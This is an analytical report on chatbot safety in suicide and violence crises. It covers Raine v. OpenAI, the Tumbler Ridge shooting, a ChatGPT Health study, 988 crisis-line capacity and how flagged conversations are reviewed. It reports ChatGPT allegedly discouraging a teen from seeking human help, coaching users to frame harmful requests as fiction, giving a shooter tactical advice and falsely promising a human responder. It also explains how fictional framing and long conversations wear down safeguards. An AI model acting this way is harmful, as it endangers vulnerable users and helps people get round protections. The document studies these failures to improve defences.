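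In *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*, the parents allege that some of ChatGPT's replies discouraged human contact. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to. After he described a difficult talk with his mother, ChatGPT allegedly called it "wise" to avoid opening up to her about his pain.

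The Raines blame changes in OpenAI's rules for how its models behave. They allege that the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm until May 2024, when OpenAI told it instead to give users space to feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time the family's allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before the death.

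Keeping a suicidal person talking can be good practice, and Judd's study treated it that way. But it is dangerous to train a model to stay in the conversation without giving it a next step for when the person does not get help. A simple fix would be to count referrals. If the system has shown Dana the number twice and nothing suggests she has used it, a third reply should offer a warm handoff, and a reviewer should look at the conversation.

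### Long conversations and fictional framing

A referral in the chatbot's reply depends on the model still following its training. In the August 2025 statement that the Raines quote, OpenAI acknowledged that parts of this training can weaken as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

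The Raines cite OpenAI's own safety results for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, which were published in the GPT-5 system card. GPT-4o responded acceptably to 100% of single prompts asking for self-harm instructions, but its score fell to 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Anthropic's models also did worse in longer conversations, though the drop was smaller. The weakness is therefore well established. Zane's last conversation lasted more than four hours, so the weakness may have played a part, but nobody has shown how much it contributed to either death.

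One remedy is to test models on conversations as long as the ones people really have. Another is to have a separate monitor decide when to escalate, instead of the model writing the replies. A model continues the conversation it is given, so hours of affectionate banter affect what it writes next. A monitor that reads the transcript but has no role to maintain in the conversation should be less susceptible to this effect.

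Fictional framing can defeat the safeguards in a single message. The Raines allege that ChatGPT at first resisted one of Adam's questions about a method and gave him crisis resources, but answered it after he replied that he was building a character. Shortly before, ChatGPT had allegedly offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing, so he may have got the idea from the chatbot. By then he had allegedly told it about his own suicidal thoughts.

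Operators can't treat every story about suicide as a confession. Most people who say they are writing fiction are telling the truth, and a novelist would have good reason to resent a call from one of their reviewers. A claim of fiction may justify helping with a scene, but operators should still consider what the person has already said about themselves when judging whether they might be in danger. The chatbot should never suggest that a user describe a request as fiction.

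### Scores that lead to no action

Besides training the model, an operator can run every message through a moderation system, a classifier that scores text for self-harm, violence and other risks. The score has no effect unless someone has written a rule linking it to an action.

The Raines allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The parents allege that OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

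If the figures are right, a threshold set too high is not enough to explain why no one was alerted. Even a 90% threshold would have been met 23 times. A rule based on the trend, such as opening a case whenever an account had ten flagged messages in a week, would also have picked out Adam's account by early April. That rule might pick out a great many other accounts too, but only OpenAI could work out how many.

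However, the numbers leave some doubt about what OpenAI knew at the time. The company also offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so anyone with the transcripts could score them later. A high score shows that the technology could recognise the danger, but doesn't by itself show that a live system produced the same score while Adam was typing, or that an employee saw it.

According to the complaint, the last image Adam uploaded showed preparations for his suicide, but the classifier scored its self-harm risk at 0%. A rule that looked only at the latest message would have missed the danger, despite months of earlier warnings that a rule covering the whole account could have used.

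The parents point out that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI had the means to block content. This supports their claim that OpenAI could have stopped a conversation, but it doesn't show that the company could have brought in a person, since a refusal needs no staff and no one to contact. A reviewer who had read all 377 messages in April 2025 might have had nobody to tell, because OpenAI stated in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy, and it introduced Trusted Contact only in May 2026.

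### The ChatGPT Health experiment

A 2026 experiment tested whether ChatGPT Health acts on danger when it recognises it. ChatGPT Health is a version of ChatGPT that gives health advice to the public, including how urgently to seek care. OpenAI launched it in January 2026, and a month later Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published the experiment in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes the experiment as the first independent safety evaluation of the tool.

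Clinicians wrote 60 short cases from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers ran each case under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. The conditions varied details such as the patient's race and gender and whether anyone played down the symptoms. Three physicians had independently assigned each case to one of four levels, from non-urgent to emergency, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Guidelines from 56 medical societies set the standard for the right level of care, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*.

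ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases. (Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) gives error rates of 48% and 35%, but these are probably the shares that the tool got right.) The tool recognised classic emergencies such as stroke. DHInsights reports that in a case of early respiratory failure, its explanation described the danger correctly, but it still advised the patient to wait.

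When the patient, a friend or a relative played down the symptoms, the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high. This is worrying for crisis detection, since people who are thinking about suicide often play it down.

The tool also has a crisis banner that reads "Help is available" and links to hotlines. According to Heise's *ChatGPT Health*, the banner appeared reliably when a fictional patient made vague, passive statements about suicide. But it was less likely to appear when the patient described a specific plan. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* quotes the researchers as writing that this may be "the most consequential failure mode" in the study.

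A high threshold can't explain that result, because a specific plan should pass any risk threshold that a vague remark passes. Something must have been wrong with how the system estimated the risk or how it linked the estimate to the banner. This failure is also the reverse of the one in the previous section, where indirect statements were missed, so an operator can't assume that a safeguard that catches subtle cases will also catch obvious ones.

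According to Medical Brief, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that it continually updates the model. That reply is a reasonable objection to treating 52% as the failure rate among real users, since the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. It is a weaker defence of the banner, which should not become less likely to appear as the danger grows, whether or not the wording is typical. Operators can test for this fault by making an invented case worse one detail at a time and checking that the response never weakens.

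### Tumbler Ridge

At Tumbler Ridge, the software raised a flag, employees read the conversations and the company decided not to tell the police.

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged her conversations, more than once according to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to two Canadian ministers. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police.

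About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed a user's violent ChatGPT logs. Some saw a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police. A spokeswoman later explained that a report required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

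On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five children and a staff member, wounded at least 25 people and killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack*, 2026).

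Most of what OpenAI has said about the case comes from a letter that O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. She confirmed the flag, the human review and the ban, and wrote that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in June. She also disclosed that the shooter had a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users had missed. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public. O'Leary did not say whether the software had flagged anything on that account before the attack.

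The letter said that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would report the June account if it found it today. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported that in March, Solomon asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year. The request was sensible because changing the criteria doesn't by itself reopen old cases.

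OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April 2026, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, 2026). Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more in September (The New York Times, 2026). Eby blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

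Later in September the US magazine Mother Jones published what it described as Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources and that OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. According to the magazine, OpenAI had closed her first account because she asked about mass killings at a famous real shopping mall. On her second account, ChatGPT reportedly advised her to frame her questions as fictional or hypothetical and to leave out real places, and then gave her tactical advice. Follman (2026) quotes the chatbot's advice to "just be clever about it" in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, a version of the article that the Canadian site The Tyee ran in November.

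The violent conversations went on for months, according to *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The reports led British Columbia's attorney general to ask for changes to the Criminal Code, and Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). It may become possible to check the quotations, since OpenAI has lost a bid to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

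### What the threshold and the ban did

OpenAI's own account shows that the threshold prevented escalation. Better reviewers might not have changed the outcome. The attack came eight months after the ban, so even someone who knew in June 2025 that it would happen could have truthfully said it was not imminent. The fault was more in the rule than in how the managers applied it. A rule that requires a target, a means and a time will also miss people who have all three in mind but don't type them, which is the reason O'Leary gave for relaxing it.

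Hindsight makes the decision about whether to call the police look easier than it was, because many people write violent scenes and almost none of them attack anyone. But some OpenAI employees wanted to call the police before anyone knew what would happen.

Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?* states that police had previously seized firearms from Van Rootselaar over mental health concerns and that she had been in hospital under the province's Mental Health Act. If so, the police already knew she might be dangerous, and one more report might have changed little. But they might also have read the conversations very differently from OpenAI's staff, who had to judge whether the risk was credible from the text alone.

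The ban may have made matters worse. It closed the account reviewers were watching but did not stop Van Rootselaar from using ChatGPT. If the Mother Jones report is accurate, she continued on an account OpenAI had not linked to her, and learned from the chatbot how to phrase her questions. A ban can leave the operator knowing less about someone who may still be dangerous. An operator that bans someone over possible violence should record a separate decision about whether to tell anyone, and reopen the case if the person returns.

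### Why silence can suit an operator

OpenAI has given privacy as a reason for restraint. O'Leary wrote that the company has to look for signs of serious violence while protecting the privacy of the vast majority, who use its products responsibly. Privacy matters on a service where hundreds of millions of people write things they would not tell their families, but it is mainly a reason to be careful about whom to tell. It does not explain the lack of a warm handoff, because a user who agrees to talk with a counsellor has chosen to share the problem.

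Operators may also face less legal risk if they stay silent, although the evidence for this is indirect. If an operator wrongly reports a user to the police, the user will know and can complain or sue, whereas a bereaved family has to find the conversation first. Alicia Shamblin found her son's conversations only after his roommate suggested checking his ChatGPT history and she reset his password. The Raines allege that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched Adam's devices.

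The lawsuits change these incentives, but not always for the better. The Tumbler Ridge survivors argue that OpenAI should have called the police when it shut down the account, so the company's review is part of the case against it. An operator could conclude that it is safer never to review conversations, although the Raine case suggests this would not protect it, because the parents use automated scores to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger, without needing to show that any employee read the messages. OpenAI said it did not report Van Rootselaar because the case did not meet its threshold, and no evidence has emerged that fear of a lawsuit affected the decision.

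### Matching the repair to the cause

The causes call for different repairs, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

| Cause | Strength of the evidence | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no way to contact anyone | Alleged in Shamblin; OpenAI's later plans make it plausible | A tool that opens a review or offers a warm handoff, and a block on promising a human who isn't there |
| A referral is the only response | Supported by OpenAI's own count of more than 100 referrals in Raine | A further step when referrals repeat or the user reports that they failed |
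| Replies become less safe in long conversations | Shown for GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests; only alleged as a cause of the deaths | Tests on long conversations and a monitor separate from the model that replies |
| The model accepts a fictional framing | Alleged in Raine; reported from undisclosed sources for Tumbler Ridge | Weighing a claim of fiction against what the user said earlier |
| Scores lead to no action, or to the wrong one | Alleged in Raine; a related failure shown in the ChatGPT Health experiment | A written action for each range of scores, and rules that look at the whole account |
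| The case does not meet the threshold | Shown for Tumbler Ridge by OpenAI's own account | Criteria that do not require a stated target, means and time |
| Privacy and liability favour silence | Privacy stated by OpenAI; liability inferred from incentives | Clear rules on when an operator may or must tell someone |

Fixing one of these problems can overload the next step. If OpenAI had sent Adam's flags to its reviewers one message at a time, his account alone would have added 377 items to their queue, and the Pulitzer Center describes a team that already cannot keep up. Grouping the flags by account would have given the reviewers one case with 377 pieces of evidence, which is less work and much easier to judge, but they would still have needed someone to contact.

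## Connecting the person to a live responder

After her second message, Dana most needs a trained counsellor who is free to talk immediately. An operator can connect her to one in several ways, which differ mainly in how much she has to do herself.

| Form | What the operator needs | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number on the screen | A correct number for the user's country | Almost nothing | The user never calls, and the operator never finds out |
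| A one-tap call or text | The same, plus a link that works on the user's device | Almost nothing | The device can't make calls, or the user reaches a queue and gives up |
| A chat with a counsellor inside the product | An agreement with a crisis service, and software that joins the two systems | Engineering, and probably a share of the counsellors' pay | The chat queue is slow, or the user closes the app and loses the connection |
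| A warm handoff | All of that, plus a signal that a counsellor has taken over | More engineering, and counsellors' time when users leave during the transfer | The user has company while waiting, but nobody comes |
| A human taking over the conversation | Trained staff around the clock, in every language the product supports | By far the most | The user can't tell whether a person or the software wrote a message |

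An operator that builds a more elaborate form should still show the number, because it works even if everything else fails. The operator should also offer more than one way to contact a responder. A call button is no use to a teenager whose parents are asleep in the next room, and Dana, who has been typing all evening, may not want to speak.

A human takeover is easiest for Dana, who would just keep typing, but it requires the operator to run a crisis service. According to the 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026), the average call lasted between about 7 and 23 minutes depending on the state, and around 14 minutes in a typical state. At 14 minutes each, 1,000 conversations a day would take 233 hours, or 29 eight-hour shifts without a break. Text conversations take longer. Working with existing crisis lines is much cheaper for the operator, but those lines need to have counsellors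 to spare.

### What ChatGPT and Claude offer now

OpenAI and Anthropic get their helpline listings from ThroughLine, which maintains a worldwide directory of crisis services. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes a small message, such as "Help is available" or "Just checking in", that appears when the company's systems detect possible distress. The trigger can be something the user typed or a page open in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The user can contact a local helpline with one click.

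OpenAI is not involved from that point. It doesn't monitor the conversation with the helpline or share the user's chats, and the counsellor can't see the user's account. This protects Dana's privacy, but it means she has to explain everything again to a stranger.

Claude's banner works much the same way. Anthropic says users can chat with a trained professional, call a helpline, or see a list of resources for their country. Common Sense Media (2026), a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, found that users could call or text 988 directly from Claude, and that Claude held firm when testers pushed back or tried to change the subject.

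These are one-tap referrals, so the user still has to make contact. They are better than a phone number alone, but they don't solve the problem in the Raine case, where more than 100 referrals, by OpenAI's count, were not enough.

### Whether people use the number

*Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988. This figure includes people who had never seen a referral, so it is weak evidence of whether someone with the number already on the screen would use it. The interviews that Zuromski and colleagues cite, in which nobody reported using a crisis line, are more relevant to that situation.

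Showing people the 988 number leads some of them to use it. For *Suicide Prevention* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, interviewed officials from 11 states and territories. All 11 said advertising campaigns had increased the number of people contacting their centres. Federal officials also credited a shorter survey at the start of 988's web chat with increasing contacts. Nobody ran a controlled test, but if cutting a few questions brings in more people, a one-tap link should do better than a number the user has to copy.

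People who reach 988 mostly speak well of it. Pew's *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes* (2026) describes a survey of 437 adults who had used 988. About 98% said it had helped, and 88% said the call had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. People who had a bad experience may have been less willing to take part, and the survey had no comparison group.

From July 2022, when 988 launched, to the end of 2024, suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% below the level expected from earlier trends. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) adds that the gap was 18% in the states that used 988 most, but cautions that the data do not show that 988 caused it. Other things also changed after 2022. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the line saves lives, so getting Dana through to a counsellor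 is worth a good deal of effort.

The evidence for warm handoffs is less direct. In health care, the term usually means that a doctor introduces the patient to a mental health worker during the same visit, instead of giving out a phone number. Studies of whether this gets more patients to later appointments have had mixed results. A chatbot handoff has the advantage of speed, since a counsellor could start within a minute instead of the following week. But a doctor can see whether the patient has met the colleague, whereas a chatbot can't tell whether the person has reached a counsellor unless the crisis line confirms it.

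Crisis services already have the technology to transfer callers and use it every day. Callers to 988 can choose a transfer to the Veterans Crisis Line, and a call that no local centre answers moves to a national one without the caller redialling. Pew reports that call centres lack good data on what happens to callers afterwards, so it is harder to find out whether people do better after a transfer.

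### Inside the 988 queue

A network of more than 200 independent centres answers 988. The system routes calls by the caller's approximate location, texts by the phone number's area code, and chats by the zip code the person enters in the opening survey. If the local centre doesn't answer, the system generally transfers the person to a national backup centre after two minutes for a call and five minutes for a text or chat.

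As GAO describes it, this routing sorts people by the service they choose, where they are and how long they have waited, but not by how much danger they are in, even though the chat survey has asked about thoughts of suicide. Crisis Text Line, a separate US service, uses software to move the texters who seem to be at highest risk to the front of its queue.

Putting the most urgent people first depends on identifying them. Someone who hints at suicide, as Dana did in her first message, could get a low score and wait longer than she would in a simple queue. Suppose crisis lines also gave priority to anyone flagged by a chatbot. If only 12% of the flags were real, as in the earlier example, most of the people who moved ahead would not be in crisis, and they would move ahead of callers whom no chatbot had flagged. A chatbot's flag should therefore connect Dana to the crisis line but not determine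 her place in the queue.

Calls get through much faster than texts and chats.

| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts, September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Share answered, September 2025 | 90% | 95% | 77% |
| Average wait, August 2025 | 32 seconds | 4 min 17 s | 3 min 24 s |

These figures come from GAO's monthly tables, which cover the whole network. Not every unanswered contact is a failure of the line, because some people change their minds and others lose the connection. But the slower response on text and chat is awkward for chatbot operators, whose users are already typing and will probably prefer those channels. Text and chat are slower partly because some states don't staff them around the clock. The conversations also last longer, although some counsellors handle more than one at a time.

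More recent figures cover only calls to local centres, which numbered about 500,000 in July 2026. Local counsellors answered 86% of these calls, about 5% moved on to the national backup centres, and about 9% ended before anyone answered. Answer rates and waiting times vary widely by state. In Ohio, where Dana lives, local centres answered 93% of calls, in an average of 22 seconds. In Texas they answered 68%, in an average of 49 seconds, and 19% of callers hung up or lost the connection before anyone answered.

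A crisis line can answer texts quickly if it has the staff. The Veterans Crisis Line, which has about 1,150 employees, took an average of 27 seconds to answer a text in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026). By contrast, 71% of the 988 centre leaders who responded to a May 2026 survey said their centre was understaffed, and almost 90% of those leaders had trouble getting the resources to hire.

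### What chatbot traffic would add

June 2024 is the best guide to how a sudden increase in texts affects 988. In May, the service received about 98,000 texts and answered 97% of them. In June, it received about 140,000 and answered 83%, and the average wait rose from just under 4 minutes to nearly 13. Officials at the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees 988, attributed the surge mainly to outside advertising campaigns and improvements to the text and chat systems.

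The share of chats answered also dropped in June, from 83% to 71%, even though there were slightly fewer chats. The probable reason is that many of the same counsellors handle both texts and chats. Texts and chats together rose by about 36,000 contacts from May, but the network answered only about 10,000 more, roughly a quarter of the increase.

If chatbots persuaded an extra 7,000 people a week to contact 988, it would receive 30,000 extra contacts over a 30-day month. The weekly figure is invented but modest, equal to 0.6% of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users in the earlier weekly estimate. The table adds the extra contacts to the figures for September 2025, first assuming that counsellors can answer no more people than they did that month, then that they can answer a quarter of the extra contacts, as in June 2024.

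| If all 30,000 people use | Increase in contacts | Share answered before | Share answered, no spare capacity | Share answered, a quarter absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 7% | 90% | 84% | 86% |
| Texts and chats | 14% | 87% | 76% | 79% |

Under the second assumption, 22,500 more contacts a month would go unanswered, whichever channel people used. Many of these would come from people who had not been using a chatbot, because everyone waits in the same queue. Waiting times would also rise and, judging by June 2024, could rise much faster than the number of contacts.

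The example is only a rough guide. Demand has grown since then, and KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) puts March 2026 volume 15% above a year earlier. Centres may have hired more people to meet the demand. Some chatbot users would have contacted 988 anyway.

Operators should still refer people to crisis services, which want the referrals. *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) recounts how Lines for Life, which runs a teen crisis line in Oregon, campaigned for a state law that requires companion chatbots to connect users in crisis to help. But somebody has to pay for the counsellors. Three federal awards totalling about $1.1 billion supported 988 over roughly the period in which it received 19.1 million contacts, which is around $60 per contact before any state money. At this rate, 30,000 more contacts a month would cost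 about $1.8 million, a modest sum for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Even with more funding, crisis lines need time to recruit and train counsellors. An official in one state told GAO that staffing was a key limit on how quickly the state's centres could answer, because turnover was high and recruitment and training were slow. Operators should therefore warn the crisis lines before launching a more prominent banner, and introduce it gradually. Similarly, before it began routing calls by location, the organisation that administers 988 estimated which states would receive the most additional calls and met their officials to plan for them.

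### What a good handoff requires

A live connection first requires an available responder, so a system that offers Dana a counsellor should know whether one is likely to be free. The 988 network already gives states and centres near-real-time figures on answer rates and waiting times. If operators had the same figures, a chatbot could tell Dana that calls are being answered in half a minute and texts in four minutes, and she could decide whether to speak aloud to get a faster answer. An operator without these figures can at least put the call button first and explain that texting may take longer.

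The service also has to suit the user's country and language. Location data can be wrong for someone who is travelling or using a VPN, so the chatbot should name the country it has assumed and let the user correct it. A text can also go to the wrong region within the right country. If Dana had moved from Texas and kept her old phone number, a text to 988 would go to a Texas centre, whose counsellors may not know what help exists in Ohio. Nationwide phone companies have until April 2027 to supply the location data that would fix this. Someone who texts in Spanish could face a longer wait, because the national backup centres work only in English, so there is no limit on how long a text can stay in the Spanish queue.

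Listings go out of date too. 988 closed its specialised service for LGBTQ young people in July 2025, so a model that had learned about it before then could still have sent users there. KFF's *988’s LGBTQ Service Rebounds After a Year-Long Trump Administration Shut Down* (2026) reported in December that the service was running again and that its use had recovered quickly. A chatbot should take helpline details from a maintained directory and never from the model's memory.

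Dana should agree to the transfer before it happens, partly out of respect and partly because a counsellor can't do much for someone who didn't want to talk and closes the window. The chatbot should ask separately whether she wants to speak with a counsellor and whether it can pass on what she has written. If she refuses both and seems to be in immediate danger, the operator has to decide whether to tell someone without her agreement.

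If Dana agrees, a short summary could save her from repeating the worst part of her evening. In three or four sentences, it might cover what she has told the chatbot tonight, whether she is alone or hurt, and what she has already tried. The full transcript would be too long to read and would include weeks of job applications. The summary should also leave out the software's estimate of her risk, because models are poor at judging severity and a reassuring score could make a counsellor less careful. Dana should be able to see and change the summary before it is sent.

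An operator can do much of this without an agreement with a crisis line. The chatbot could draft an opening message and let Dana send it, much as ChatGPT already suggests ways to start a conversation with a trusted contact. OpenAI's helpline page offers a simple opening message for people who are nervous: "I've never done this before. Can you help?"

The chatbot should also tell the user truthfully whether they are about to talk to a person, who that person works for and how long the wait may be. It must never claim that a human is coming when none is, as ChatGPT allegedly did with Zane Shamblin. It should be equally honest about the limits of confidentiality. OpenAI's page tells users that a listener may, in rare cases, involve emergency services. This warning might put some people off calling, but someone who found out only when the police arrived might never confide in a crisis line again.

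Some people will not get through, so the pathway needs a fallback. OpenAI advises users who find a line busy to keep trying, and to try text or chat while they wait. Trying text or chat makes sense only if they stay on the phone, since in August 2025 texts took on average eight times as long to answer as calls. A person in crisis is unlikely to look for this advice on a help page, so the chatbot should ask after two or three minutes whether someone has answered, and suggest another route if not. If the user has already hurt themselves or is about to, it should direct them to 911 immediately rather than wait for 988.

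The last requirement is follow-up. The next day, a chatbot could ask Dana whether she reached anyone, whether it helped, and whether she and the counsellor made a plan for the next time she feels this way. In the survey of people who had used 988, two-thirds had made such a plan, and those who had were more likely to say the call had helped and had kept them from acting on their thoughts. Claude's digital safety plan could serve the same purpose for someone who never got through.

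Operators can also use follow-up to learn whether the handoff works. Oregon's law requires platforms to report data on crisis referrals, but a referral count doesn't measure how many people got through. If an operator knows how many people tapped the button, and its partner reports how many reached a counsellor, the operator can see where people drop out. Totals are enough for this, so the operator doesn't need to know what anyone told the counsellor.

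### Whether the chatbot should stop while the person waits

Even a good handoff leaves a gap of seconds or minutes before a human answers. AB 1988 would have the AI stay silent during that gap after a second credible sign of crisis. The *Bill Analysis* (2026) by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses many of the state's therapists, reprints the bill's findings. According to these findings, people in a suicidal or violent moment often have narrowed, repetitive thoughts rather than a fixed intention, and interrupting those thoughts and adding timed pauses can make emotions less intense and reduce impulsive behaviour. The findings attribute this to crisis counselling research but name no studies.

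Another reason to stop is that safeguards weaken in long conversations, so the chatbot may be least reliable when the user has been talking to it for hours. A chatbot that is good company also gives the user less reason to call anyone. Dana might press the 988 link if it is in front of her and the conversation is on hold.

The argument against ending the conversation is that a sudden silence can feel like rejection. Miers and Yeh warn that this can frustrate people or deepen their shame, just as an unwanted hotline number can. They point to Question, Persuade, Refer, a suicide prevention protocol that puts trust and open conversation before an offer of help. They also cite a study of more than 1,000 users of the companion chatbot Replika, in which 30 people said it had helped them avoid suicide. These people chose to use Replika and judged its effect on themselves, so the study can't show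 how many would have survived without it. Still, it suggests that some users would lose something valuable if the chatbot went quiet.

Anthropic lets Claude end persistently abusive conversations, but has told it not to when users show signs that they might hurt themselves or cause imminent harm to others, according to *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’*.

A serious weakness of the bill as it stood in April 2026 is that it set no limit on how long the moderator's review, and therefore the silence, could last. An earlier version set the pause at 20 minutes. A committee of the California Board of Behavioral Sciences recommended supporting the bill, but board staff asked its author to consider a time limit and minimum training for moderators, and asked what evidence supported the 72-hour window. If moderators took an hour, which is OpenAI's target for reviewing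 Trusted Contact cases, Dana could spend it looking at a fixed message. She could also open a different chatbot in a few seconds, perhaps one with weaker safeguards.

Neither side's evidence settles whether the software should keep replying. A counsellor who slows a conversation down stays with the person during the pause, so findings from counselling may not apply to software that stops replying. The case for continuing relies on the experience of people who chose to use chatbots, and on good practice for human helpers, who don't have a language model's faults.

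A better approach would be to stop the ordinary conversation without leaving Dana alone. The chatbot would drop the job applications and any role-play, and refuse anything that could help her hurt herself. It would keep its messages short, ask whether she is safe and whether anyone has answered, and encourage her to stay near other people. It wouldn't act as her therapist or open new subjects that might keep her from calling. Once a counsellor had replied, it would tell her it was stepping back and then stay silent, so that she had only one conversation to follow. If she refused every offer of help, it would stay in this limited mode while a reviewer looked at the case.

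Stopping the chatbot completely makes more sense when it has become part of the danger, for example by agreeing with a user that nobody would miss her. A separate monitor should then cut off the model, show her a message that clinicians wrote in advance, and let her reach a live counsellor with one tap.

When a user threatens someone else, the system should immediately stop giving any help that could be used in an attack, but it can continue the conversation because the user may reveal who is in danger.

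## Reviewing flagged conversations and deciding whom to alert

While Dana decides whether to press the 988 link, her second message may also be in the operator's review queue. The reviewer has to judge from the text alone whether she is in danger, then decide whether to alert someone else or leave it to her to seek help.

### Who reads the conversation

OpenAI explains in its April 2026 statement on community safety that trained staff read a flagged message together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. Reviewers have limited access to user data and work under confidentiality rules.

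That account is mainly about violence. For self-harm, OpenAI mentions only a small team of specially trained people. In Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, asks for "hard numbers" on how many chats the company flags each day, how many people review them and how long they spend on each.

The content of reviewers' training matters as much as the number of reviewers. A reviewer who knows the company's usage policies can tell whether a message breaks a rule, but Dana has broken none. Judging how much danger she is in is clinical work, and clinicians do it by asking questions, which a reviewer usually can't do. The reviewer should at least see how Dana answered when the chatbot asked whether she was safe. Trained non-clinicians could read flagged conversations first, with a clinician on every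 shift for cases in which the operator might alert someone.

Reviewers also need the authority to act. Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the employees who wanted to call the police had to persuade senior managers, and they failed. A reviewer should be able to offer Dana a live responder without anyone's approval. Telling a third party is serious enough to need a second opinion, but someone must be on duty at all hours to give it and must answer within a fixed time.

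The operator should record each decision. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, AB 1988 would require the moderator to document the basis for the course of action. Under the operator's policy, the committee explains, this could include ending the pause, suspending the account or notifying "appropriate contacts or authorities". Sharon Bauer, a Toronto privacy lawyer quoted in Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*, wanted to know whether OpenAI had documented its reasons for not contacting the police.

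Decisions to do nothing need the most careful records, because nobody outside the company will complain about them at the time. A useful record would show what the reviewer read, how serious the danger seemed, whom the operator told and in what words, and when each step happened. Because the record would also contain sensitive details about a person in crisis, few people should be able to open it, and the operator should set a date for deleting it.

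Published target times, such as OpenAI's one hour for Trusted Contact cases, are shorter than the few measured results. When OpenAI launched alerts to parents in September 2025, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that they would probably arrive hours after a worrying conversation. Common Sense Media tested the alerts that November with explicit messages about suicide, and they took 24 hours or more, according to Engadget. OpenAI may have become faster since, but an alert a day later would be useless for a message like Dana's second one.

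### How many reviewers it takes

In the earlier worked example, a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flagged 11,335 of every million users in a week, and about 12% of those flags were correct. Reading the flagged conversations at ten minutes each takes about 1,890 hours. If a reviewer can spend 30 hours a week reading, the operator needs 63 reviewers per million users. The remaining working hours go to training, breaks and discussing difficult cases, and this time away from reading also protects the staff. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by content moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

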